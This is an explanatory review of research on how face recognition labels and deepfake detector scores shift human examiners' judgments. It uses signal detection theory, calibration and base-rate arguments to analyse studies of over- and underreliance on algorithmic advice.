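# How algorithm outputs bias human face matching and judgments of media authenticity

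## Face comparison, authenticity examination and the outputs of algorithms

Face comparison means deciding whether images show the same person. Authenticity examination means deciding whether a photograph, video or sound recording is genuine, fabricated or altered. One kind of fake is the deepfake, which uses artificial intelligence to imitate a real person's face or voice. Courts, police forces, border agencies and newsrooms depend on people who do this work, many of whom now use software that produces its own answer.

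Suppose a court asks an examiner whether a video is authentic. When the examiner opens the file, the screen shows "92% fake" before the video starts. The examiner then watches it, notices a blurred edge along the jaw and concludes that it is a deepfake. The court now has a score and an expert opinion that agree. If the examiner would have reached the same opinion without the score, the opinion adds substantial support. But the examiner may have looked for faults because of the score, or relied on it to decide a doubtful case. The opinion then partly repeats the score, and a court that treats them as independent counts some of the evidence twice. This is a realistic concern, because seeing an answer shifts people's own answers in experiments on face comparison. How much it matters depends on what "92%" means and on how accurate the examiner and the software each are alone.

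### The three tasks

Face matching means deciding whether two images of unfamiliar faces show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* lists border control, criminal investigations and sales of age-restricted goods among its uses. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that many of the people who do it have no formal training. When the comparison may become evidence, it goes to a specialist. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body of researchers and practitioners, distinguishes facial examiners, who give expert evidence, from facial reviewers, a more varied group. The working group's guidelines recommend morphological analysis, which *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*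 describes as a thorough description and comparison of features across the whole face. Specialists often report how strongly the images support one answer or the other. The software may show them a label such as "same person", a match score (the algorithm's measure of how similar the faces are), or both.

*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes SARI, the face recognition system that Italian police use. An operator uploads a still, typically from a security camera, and SARI compares it with more than ten million stored images. It always returns 50 faces, ranked by similarity and shown with percentages, and never reports a match, so there is a top-ranked face even when the person sought is not in the database. The operator looks through the faces four or eight at a time and can open any of them side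 by side with the suspect's image. Other lists are longer. In the case of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested in Michigan, the state police had a list of 243 images and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth (*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 2026).

Authenticity examination is spread across more occupations. Forensic examiners do it for courts, journalists do it to verify footage, and content moderators and staff who check identities online do it too. The software they can use has no standard form of output. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial services and found that some return a category, others a confidence for each category, and others a verdict in free text. Some detectors can also colour the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust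 Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) found that one common way of drawing these maps reflected the detector's workings less faithfully as the detector became worse at telling fake from real. The maps are therefore a poor guide to material the detector handles badly, which is where an examiner would most want help.

### How a face recognition system reaches its answer

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each face image into a template, which is a list of numbers. It then compares two templates and produces a match score. Pairs of images of the same person usually score higher than pairs of different people, but the two ranges can overlap, so whoever runs the system must choose a threshold above which it reports "same person". Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

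Agencies usually choose the threshold by the false match rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that score above it. Edakoth and colleagues used passport-style photographs of 2,091 people to find the thresholds that gave each of four commercial algorithms a false match rate of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. They had to do this separately for each algorithm because vendors use different scales, so a score of 0.8 from one system is not necessarily equivalent to 0.8 from another.

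A database search makes one comparison for every stored face, so the same threshold produces many more false matches than it would in a single comparison. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search through ten million photographs would yield about ten false matches. An agency can raise the threshold to compensate. For investigations, it can also search without one. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, represents an investigative search with a threshold of zero. The system then returns the nearest faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person has to decide whether any of them match.

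### What "92% fake" means

A deepfake detector is typically a neural network that its developers have trained on examples of real and fake media. For each frame it produces a raw number, which a mathematical function converts into a detector score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.92 appears on the screen as "92%". To score whole videos in *DF26*, a benchmark of recent AI-generated videos, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran several frame-by-frame detectors on 32 evenly spaced frames and averaged the scores. Averaging can hide a short manipulation. If 4 of the 32 frames score 0.99 and the others 0.10, the video scores 0.21. Comparing the score with a threshold, commonly 0.5, then gives the label.

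Even whether a higher number means that the media is more likely to be fake needs checking. Neural Defend, one of the services that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, reports a confidence score for whichever label each of its checks assigns, so "92%" beside "genuine" corresponds to a fake score of 8%.

A score of "92% fake" means a 92% chance that the video is fake only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that 92% of all the items it scores at 0.92 are fake. Training does not guarantee this. Biswas grouped items by score, measured the gap between the score and the actual share of fakes in each group, and averaged the gaps. Across 61 combinations of a detector with a generator (a program that makes fakes), the average gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.58. It was small where the detector could distinguish that generator's output from real faces and large where it could not, and the relation was nearly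 linear for each of the three detectors.

In the same work, about 100 labelled frames from a generator were typically enough to correct the scores and reduce the gap to between 0.03 and 0.05. But an examiner seldom knows which generator might have made a suspect video. When Biswas fitted the correction on familiar generators and applied it unchanged to the rest, the gap averaged 0.03 where the detector distinguished real from fake well and 0.45 where it performed near chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) introduces a detector with a gap of 0.014 on a standard collection, compared with 0.056 for an overconfident rival. I expect neither figure to hold for an unfamiliar generator.

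What a detector's score means also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose the makers of a hypothetical detector test it on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real videos, and it gives the score "92%" to 92 of the fakes and 8 of the real ones. The score is perfectly calibrated on that set, since 92 of the 100 videos that received it are fake. Now a news agency runs the detector on everything it receives, 100,000 videos of which 1,000 are fake. If the detector behaves as before, 92 fakes and 792 real videos get the same score, so a video marked "92% fake" is fake about one time in ten. Examiners receive videos that somebody already suspects, so the share of fakes among them is surely higher than the agency's 1%, but nobody knows it exactly. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for a fake than for a real video, is 11.5 in both settings.

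Even that figure applies only if new videos resemble the ones in the test. A detector trained to find traces of face swaps may miss a scene generated entirely by a newer program, and can still give a confident score.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of correct answers mixes how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart with how readily that person gives one of the answers. Signal detection theory separates them. A hit is the answer "fake" to a fake item, or "same" to a same-person pair. A false alarm is the answer "fake" to a real item, or "same" to a pair of different people. From the two rates come sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

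d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person answers "fake" equally often to fakes and to real items. A person with a positive c requires a lot of evidence before answering "fake", while a person with a negative c gives that answer readily.

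Here are two invented participants who each judge 100 fake and 100 real videos.

| | "Fake" answers to fakes | "Fake" answers to real videos | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Participant B | 69 | 7 | 81% | 1.97 | 0.49 |

B gets fewer answers right than A but is practically as good at telling the videos apart. B is just more reluctant to say "fake". If a label on the screen changed A's pattern of answers into B's, it would have shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity.

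For detectors, researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which is the detector's equivalent of the criterion, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly if its threshold is badly placed. On a small set of 100 images that Deshmukh and colleagues picked to be hard, the commercial service TruthScan had an AUROC of 92%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the 21 real photographs but only 28 of the 79 fakes, so an answer of "real" from such a tool is weak evidence that an image is authentic.

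### People and detectors working alone

Unfamiliar faces are harder to match than most people assume. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports average accuracy between 60% and 90% on many laboratory tests. Much of this variation comes from the photographs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites 89.9% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses well-lit, front-facing images, and 66% on the Kent test, where pose, lighting and expression vary. Carragher and Hancock also report that training courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by around six percentage points or not at all, and that professional experience does not guarantee skill, although facial examiners as a group outperform the public. Professionals also struggle with candidate lists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites a study in which examiners were right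 about 70% of the time with lists of eight faces, and another in which longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer hits.

Algorithms match faces in good photographs far more accurately than people do. In NIST's test of more than 350 algorithms, one whose best ranking was 112th missed about 1% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026.

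The few false matches that remain are difficult for people as well. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained participants a mix of same-person pairs and pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as highly similar. Participants did not see the algorithms' answers. They recognised 67% of the same-person pairs. They wrongly answered "same" to 8.5% of the different-person pairs from the most lenient band of thresholds and to 21% of those from the strictest band, and d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter threshold therefore leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch, but those errors are harder to detect. The exact rates depend on the design, since nine of every twelve pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged participants to answer "different".

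There is no such clear ranking for judging authenticity. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found that people did better than detectors in some and worse in others, with measures too varied for easy comparison. Newer studies disagree just as widely, and differences in the clips they used explain much of the disagreement. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 hearing participants in person on clips with sound. They were 88.0% accurate and called 11.2% of authentic clips fake. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to participants who were mostly students from technical universities. These participants caught 74.5% of the fakes in an older collection but 52.6% of those from seven recent video generators, and recognised about 76% of the real clips in both.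 Their sensitivity therefore fell from roughly 1.35 to 0.77. When people err, they tend to miss fakes. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), which collected 960 judgments from crowd workers, the workers rarely called an authentic video manipulated but missed many manipulations.

Detectors' performance drops more when the material changes. The nine that Shykula and colleagues tested had all been trained on an older set of manipulated faces. Their AUROCs were 76% to 94% on the older collection and 44% to 70% on the recent videos. Old training data accounts for much of the loss. Retraining the best of the nine on one recent generator raised its average from 76.0% to 82.3%, but retraining it on another lowered the average to 72.3%. A better design can also help considerably. The detector in *TwinD* (2026), from November, averaged 95.6% on 17 generators absent from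 its training, 20.8 points above the best earlier detector. *CivicBench* (2026), from the same month, still found that every detector it tested lost accuracy away from its training data. For fakes that actually circulated, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a collection from social media in 2024 on which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

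Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, gave 200 people and 95 detectors the same test. On a standard benchmark, individual people averaged 74.3% and individual detectors 61.0%. On videos that volunteers had filmed with their own devices, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%, which is close to guessing. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos.

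Detectors can pick up differences between real and fake videos that people miss. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, participants judged 25.2% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a real first frame to be fake, along with 24.0% of the real clips. They could not tell the two apart, yet three detectors had AUROCs of about 80% to 84% on those fakes. An examiner has more time and better tools than a student watching a five-second clip. Still, if an examiner sees a high detector score for such a video and then points to a visible flaw along the jaw, that flaw may have little to do with what the detector measured.

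## How "same person" and "different people" labels change face comparisons

Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithms' answers from their participants because earlier experiments had found that seeing them influences people. But staff who review face comparisons at work often see such answers.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three of those earlier experiments, modelled on electronic passport gates. A gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and an operator is supposed to catch its mistakes while watching up to seven gates at once. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces. One photograph in each pair came from a controlled session and the other from a student card. Only 15 of the pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at real borders. A coloured label in the corner read "same", "different"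 or "unresolved", the last for travellers the gate cannot decide about. The experimenters chose the labels themselves, without an algorithm, and made 60% of them correct, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

Participants in the first experiment were told that most labels were correct but some were not, and that they should ignore all of the labels. Participants in the second were given the same warning but were asked to check each pair of faces carefully before answering. Accuracy was as follows:

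| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check pairs, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check pairs, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Participants who were trying to ignore the labels still did eight or nine percentage points worse when the label was wrong than when it was correct. Asking them to check the labels instead roughly doubled the gap. They noticed the difference only 48% of the time when two different people were labeled "same," the error that lets an impostor through.

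In the second experiment, participants rejected even correct labels on 15% of same-person pairs and 30% of different-person pairs. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that obviously wrong labels early in the task had made participants trust the labels less. For the third experiment, they therefore removed all wrong labels from the first two of the three blocks, and in the first block they also told participants after every answer whether it was right. In the last block, which included wrong labels again, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs.

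The 39-point difference should be treated with caution because each participant saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label in that block, so the lower figure is based on thirty answers. Accuracy with wrong labels was reliably worse than in the first experiment but not reliably worse than in the second. Besides learning to trust the labels, participants learned from the feedback that most pairs showed the same person (65 of the 70 in each block). Their accuracy on different-person pairs marked "unresolved" was as low as 40% in this experiment. Some of the extra errors probably came from a growing habit of answering "same", whatever the label.

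### Attention or criterion

Fysh and Bindemann suggested, only for that last block, that participants may have been attending to the labels instead of using the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, treated this as a general explanation of the label effect and set out to test it against another explanation.

One explanation is that a label draws attention away from the faces. People would then get less information from them and become worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, so sensitivity (d′) should fall with either label. The other explanation is that people take in the faces as well as before, but a "same" label lowers the resemblance they require before answering "same", and a "different" label raises it. The criterion (c) should then move while sensitivity stays the same.

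Fysh and Bindemann's averages allow a rough version of the test. A "same" label is correct on a same-person pair and wrong on a different-person pair, so the results in the table above can be regrouped by label. In the first experiment, participants answered "same" to 81% of same-person pairs and 39% of different-person pairs when the label was "same", and to 72% and 31% when it was "different". Sensitivity (d′) was therefore 1.16 with the "same" label and 1.08 with the "different" label, and the criterion (c) was −0.30 and −0.04. In the second experiment, d′ was 0.99 and 0.94, and c was −0.54 and 0.06. In both experiments, the label barely changed sensitivity but shifted the criterion. The shift was larger in the second experiment, where participants were not told to ignore the labels.

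Howard and colleagues had a larger sample and included a group that saw no labels. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and dropped 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest judged twelve pairs on paper, half of them showing the same person. The researchers used a commercial algorithm to pick difficult pairs, either similar-looking strangers or dissimilar photographs of one person. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person", with "not sure" in the middle. The researchers told one group that a computer had already judged each pair and another that a human had, while a third group just compared the faces. Each pair was labeled "same" for half the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

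The main analysis counted any degree of certainty that the faces matched as an answer of "same", and "not sure" as "different".

| Label shown | Hits | False alarms | d′ (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 (1.09 to 1.38) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.53) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) |

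The last two columns follow from the two before them. For the "same" label, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so:

d′ = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25

c = −½(0.58 − 0.67) = 0.05

For the "different" label, z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.17) is −0.95:

d′ = 0.41 − (−0.95) = 1.36

c = −½(0.41 − 0.95) = 0.27

The slight differences from the published d′ values come from rounding.

A "same" label raised both hits and false alarms, as a lower criterion would. Sensitivity was nearly identical with a "different" label and with no label. It was slightly lower with a "same" label, but the intervals overlap. If the labels had drawn much attention away from the faces, sensitivity should have dropped clearly below 1.39 with both labels. Howard and colleagues repeated the analysis using the whole scale, with stricter and looser definitions of a "same" answer. The area under the resulting curve, the counterpart of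 a detector's AUROC, varied by less than 0.02.

The paper describes the shift as a full step on the answer scale, which is true near the middle of the scale. Volunteers who saw "same" were about as likely to be at least somewhat certain of a match as volunteers who saw "different" were to choose "not sure" or an answer closer to a match. Averaged over all answers, ratings moved by 0.39 of a step.

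Labels can raise or lower accuracy even when sensitivity stays stable. Howard and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each label, so it doesn't capture the effect of a label being right or wrong. If every label had been correct and the volunteers had reacted to each as they did in the experiment, they would have had 72% hits and 17% false alarms, or 77.5% correct overall. If every label had been wrong, they would have had 66% hits and 25% false alarms, or 70.5% correct. Without labels they got about 75% right. The gains and losses cancelled out in the experiment because half the labels were wrong. They wouldn't cancel out at work, and whether it is irrational to let a label move the criterion depends on how often that label is right.

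### What the averages leave open

The result is strong evidence against a large loss of attention but much weaker evidence against a small one. Suppose volunteers copied the label on 7% of the pairs without using the faces, and judged the other 93% exactly as the group without labels did. They would score 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.70 = 72% hits and 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.19 = 25% false alarms under a "same" label, and 65% and 18% under a "different" label. The actual figures were 72% and 25% under "same" and 66% and 17% under "different". Such copying would lower d′ only from about 1.4 to about 1.3 and the area under the curve by about 0.02, and the experiment could hardly have detected either change. So a modest criterion shift on every pair and copying on 7% of pairs fit these averages about equally well.

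The averages also don't show who was influenced. Each volunteer judged only about three same-person pairs and three different-person pairs under each label. Someone who gets all three right has a hit rate of 100%, for which z has no finite value, so Howard and colleagues had to pool everyone's answers before calculating d′ and c. The 7% in the example could mean that every volunteer copied the label occasionally, or equally that about 16 of the 223 who saw labels copied them every time while the others ignored them. An agency would want to know which, because it could retrain or reassign a few reviewers who copy, but would need to change the procedure if everyone is slightly influenced.

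The study also used only twelve face pairs. The shift in ratings was statistically reliable across the whole set, but for only six pairs individually. All twelve pairs were hard, so the results show little about the easy comparisons that make up most of a border officer's work.

Even a true criterion shift could reflect a change in either perception or decision-making. Howard and colleagues place the bias at a higher level of decision-making, after perception, but a change in c cannot establish that. The same problem arises in other perceptual tasks. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience with decision biases* (2026) gives the example of someone in a dark room who presses a button on seeing a faint light. If the person is fined for every missed light, they press more often, with more hits and more false alarms. They may now see more lights or may just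 be more willing to press. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) makes the same point about experiments with two possible answers, where a shift in perception and a shift in decision can produce identical data.

A "same person" label might make two noses look more alike, or it might leave their appearance unchanged and make people more willing to answer "same person". A border officer would make the same mistake in either case. The first effect would be worse for a facial examiner who writes down a comparison feature by feature, because the label would then affect the description as well as the conclusion.

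### Labels from a computer and labels from a person

Before the task, Howard and colleagues asked one group whether they trusted a computer to identify a person, and 56% said yes and 8% said no. When another group was asked about a human, 53% said yes and 18% said no. More volunteers distrusted a human than a computer, but labels from either source influenced them about equally. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised hits by 5.8 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a computer and by 5.2 points when it supposedly came from a human. False alarms rose by 8.7 and 8.3 points, respectively.

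This suggests that the effect isn't specific to algorithms and that people lean towards an answer they have just seen, whoever gave it. Fysh and Bindemann cite a study by Menon, White and Kemp that points the same way. Participants in that study matched faces less accurately after being led to believe that two different people were the same person.

The human and computer labels had nearly equal effects, but this comparison is imprecise. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of eight or nine points on the difference between the two effects, which is as large as the effects themselves. The study could therefore have missed a human label having half or twice the influence of a computer label. Each volunteer also saw labels from only one source, so nobody had to choose between a computer's answer and a person's. The human source was anonymous, and an officer may defer more to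 an experienced colleague than to a stranger, or more to a system that has been right all year than to either.

Research in other fields has found mixed responses to algorithms' advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, review studies in which people resist such advice, especially when they consider themselves experts. In other studies they review, people prefer it to a person's advice, for instance when the task seems hard. They also cite a face matching study by Carragher and colleagues in which participants who trusted the algorithm more than they trusted another person gained more from its help. Trust can therefore matter in some conditions, although Howard and colleagues detected no effect of it.

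### Harder comparisons

If people rely on a label because they are unsure about the faces, the label should affect them more when the faces are harder to compare. Surgical masks can be used to test this because Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, found that masking even one of the two faces makes matching much less accurate.

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed 150 new participants the same twelve pairs. One group saw the pairs with labels, a second with labels and a digital mask over the right-hand face, and a third with neither. The labels were again right half the time. The difference in c between the two labels was 0.21 without masks, close to the 0.22 in the earlier experiment, and 0.45 with masks.

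Nearly all of the increase in the labels' effect with masks came from false alarms, in which participants judged two different people to be the same person. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised hits by seven points both with and without masks, but it raised false alarms from 16% to 21% without masks and from 13% to 33% with them. Participants' average certainty was 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3 in both groups.

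The label shifted the criterion by 0.21 without masks and 0.45 with them, but this does not necessarily mean that masks made people trust the label more. In signal detection theory, a label of fixed weight shifts the criterion more when the faces provide less information, in inverse proportion to sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity averaged about 1.70 without masks and 0.93 with them, so a label with the same weight in both groups would produce a shift of 0.21 × 1.70 ÷ 0.93, or 0.38, in the masked group. This is not far below the observed 0.45. If participants combined the label and the faces as the theory prescribes, most of the apparent rise in the label's influence could come from weaker evidence in the faces.

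In the masked group, d′ was 1.19 with "different" labels and 0.67 with "same" labels. This gap is much larger than in the 2020 experiment and raises the question of attention again. However, the group had about 50 people, the intervals overlap, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the labels. Nobody judged masked faces without a label, so there is no baseline to show whether the labels lowered sensitivity. The attention account therefore remains untested for masked faces, the comparisons where people find the faces least helpful.

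In a second study, Barragan and colleagues told participants how accurate the supposed algorithm was. With masked faces, the criterion shift was 0.25 for participants told it was 95% accurate and 0.16 for those told 65%, compared with 0.45 in the first study, which gave no accuracy figure. They conclude that making reviewers aware of possible errors reduces the bias. However, this compares two separate studies, and only the reduction at 65% was statistically reliable.

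Kokje and colleagues' results fit this conclusion badly. Their 94 participants used a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time throughout, but were told in different blocks that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. When the algorithm was wrong, participants did better if they had been told its accuracy was unknown than if they had been told it was 95%. Being told 70% also helped when the algorithm was wrong, but made them slightly worse when it was right. A label seems to have less influence when people are told the algorithm's accuracy is low, and may have more when they are told it is high.

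Time pressure, like masks, makes matching harder. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, and then saw the algorithm's label. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. Part of that difference arose because hurried first answers were less accurate, so they disagreed more often with the mostly correct algorithm. Confidence made a larger difference. When the label was wrong, participants switched to it on 33% of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 6.7% where they had called it definite.

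This dependence on difficulty is a problem for the earlier experiments. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, object that the experiments with fictitious algorithms assigned labels without regard to which pairs a real algorithm would get wrong. The same pairs tend to be difficult for people and algorithms, so real errors are not spread at random. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that a modern commercial system would have judged all of their pairs correctly. Edakoth and colleagues showed that the pairs such a system gets wrong can be hard for reviewers too, so a "same" label probably has more influence on those pairs than these experiments measured.

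## Accepting an algorithm's errors and overruling its correct answers

Overreliance is accepting an algorithm's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. The same reviewer can do both in one session. For example, a hypothetical participant who judges 84 pairs of faces with an algorithm that is right on 78 of them could accept some of its 6 wrong answers and reject some of its right ones.

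| | Participant accepts the answer | Participant rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right (78 pairs) | 67 pairs, all correct | 11 pairs, all wrong (underreliance) |
| Algorithm wrong (6 pairs) | 3 pairs, all wrong (overreliance) | 3 pairs, all correct |

The participant gets 70 pairs right (83%), while the algorithm alone would get 78 (93%). The participant corrects three of the algorithm's errors but also overrules eleven of its correct answers.

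Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, u the share of its correct answers that the person rejects, and o the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. The accuracy of the final answers is then:

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

This exceeds a, the accuracy of the algorithm alone, only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce:

(1 − a)(1 − o) > a × u

The more accurate an algorithm is, the fewer of its correct answers a reviewer can reject and still improve on it. Even a reviewer who catches every error must reject less than about 7.7% of the correct answers from a 93% accurate algorithm, and less than 0.1% from a 99.9% accurate one.

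Measuring how much an algorithm's label influences people requires knowing how they judge the same face pairs without it. The rates at which they accept its errors and overrule its correct answers aren't enough, because a person who accepts a wrong "same" might have answered "same" anyway.

### Better than before, worse than the algorithm

Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Untrained online participants living in the UK judged 84 face pairs alone, then another 84 with the label "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" underneath. Control groups saw "offline" instead. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The labels came from a real neural network, but it got every pair right, so the researchers reversed its answer on selected pairs to create errors. In the first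 four experiments, these were the pairs closest to the network's threshold.

| Help in the second half | Algorithm alone | Participants, first half | Participants, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Label and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Label | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Label, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Label | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
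| Label, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Label, wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Label, wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| None (range of five control groups) | – | 74.9–77.8% | 75.1–76.9% |

Labels from the accurate systems raised accuracy by 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. But each group that received these labels was still less accurate than the algorithm that produced them.

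Most of the shortfall in the first experiment came from underreliance. Participants gave wrong answers to 16.5% of the 84 aided pairs, or about 14 pairs each, while the algorithm was wrong on only two. A participant with the average number of mistakes must therefore have rejected about twelve correct labels, even if they accepted both of the algorithm's errors. Participants knew that the system would be right 97.6% of the time, and copying every label would have produced only two mistakes. The instructions encouraged some disagreement by asking them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong, but they had little idea which of its answers to correct.

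Participants also relied too much on the labels. Wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 10 points on same-person pairs and 12 points on different-person pairs, relative to the change in the control group. These estimates come from only four pairs of faces, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

The 54.8% accurate system did no measurable harm to average accuracy, even when participants didn't know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can partly gauge a system's accuracy by using it. That is possible, but the averages don't require it. In the first experiment, again relative to the control group, a correct label raised accuracy by about 8.8 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 11.2. If people reacted to the poor system's labels in exactly the same way, their accuracy should change by:

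0.55 × 8.8 − 0.45 × 11.2 = −0.2 points

The actual gains over the control groups were less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from this prediction. So people who relied on a bad system as heavily as on a good one could have produced much the same averages.

### Errors that people would have caught alone

Human review makes most sense if people and algorithms fail on different pairs. Carragher and Hancock found that the network's similarity scores correlated with the accuracy of people working alone at 0.56 for same-person pairs and −0.27 for different-person pairs (negative because more similar strangers are harder to tell apart). The pairs that are hard for people and for the network therefore overlap only partly, particularly when they show different people. Some pairs that the network scored close to its threshold were easy for more than 90% of participants, so a reviewer should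 be able to correct the algorithm if it gets such pairs wrong.

The fifth experiment tested this by giving two systems the same number of errors in different places. One system was wrong on eight easy pairs, which 89% to 99% of unaided participants had judged correctly, and the other was wrong on eight of the hardest pairs. Carragher and Hancock expected participants using the first system to overrule its obvious errors, accept its other labels and beat the algorithm.

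Participants whose system mislabelled eight easy pairs would have scored above 99% if they had accepted all the correct labels and judged those eight pairs as well as unaided people do. They scored 82.9%, and their improvement did not differ reliably from that of the group whose system erred on hard pairs. Wrong labels lowered accuracy on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones. The difficulty of the pairs cannot explain the drop, because other participants saw the same pairs with correct labels or none.

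The group again rejected correct labels as well as missing errors. They averaged about 14 wrong answers each, but the algorithm made only eight errors, so they must have rejected at least about six correct labels. Obvious errors may have made them doubt correct labels, but the published averages are not enough to establish that.

### A real algorithm's errors

Carragher and Hancock created the network's errors themselves, so their results don't show how people respond to errors a system actually makes. Kokje and colleagues showed participants the actual answers of their 93% accurate algorithm, an openly available model called Facenet. Their first experiment varied the stated accuracy, and two more varied how often the faces belonged to different people and whether a similarity rating accompanied the label. Participants did 19.3 points worse with wrong advice than with correct advice in the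 first experiment and 29.2 points worse in the third.

The figures below, estimated from the paper's regression coefficients, are the chances that a typical participant in each condition answers a typical pair correctly.

| Experiment and condition | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: stated accuracy 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 1: stated accuracy 70% | 94% | 79% |
| 1: accuracy unknown | 95% | 80% |
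| 2: 50% different-person pairs | 92% | 71% |
| 2: 10% different-person pairs | 94% | 64% |
| 2: 5% different-person pairs | 93% | 77% |
| 3: label only | 96% | 70% |
| 3: label and similarity rating | 97% | 63% |

Results differed greatly between correct and wrong advice in every condition, but the differences between conditions are much less certain. In the first experiment, none of the direct comparisons between stated accuracies was statistically reliable, so the apparent benefit of not knowing the algorithm's accuracy needs further testing. The wrong-advice column is also based on only 14 pairs in the first experiment and three per condition in the second.

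The gap probably overstates what the labels did, because the faces the algorithm got wrong may also be hard for people. Of Facenet's 14 errors, 11 were on photographs from a database of Arab faces, while 88% of the participants in the first experiment were white. People tend to be worse at matching faces of another ethnicity, so some of the gap would probably have remained without labels. Carragher and Hancock's comparison with control groups is better evidence that labels themselves cause errors. Kokje and colleagues add that the problem also arises with a real system's errors.

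As a group, participants again failed to outperform the algorithm, although many individuals did. In the first experiment, 40 of 94 beat it when they didn't know its accuracy, and 30 or 31 did in the other two aided conditions. But 30 also beat it without any advice. The photographs were close-cropped frontal views taken minutes apart, which made them easy to match, so beating the algorithm in this experiment is poor evidence that a participant worked well with it.

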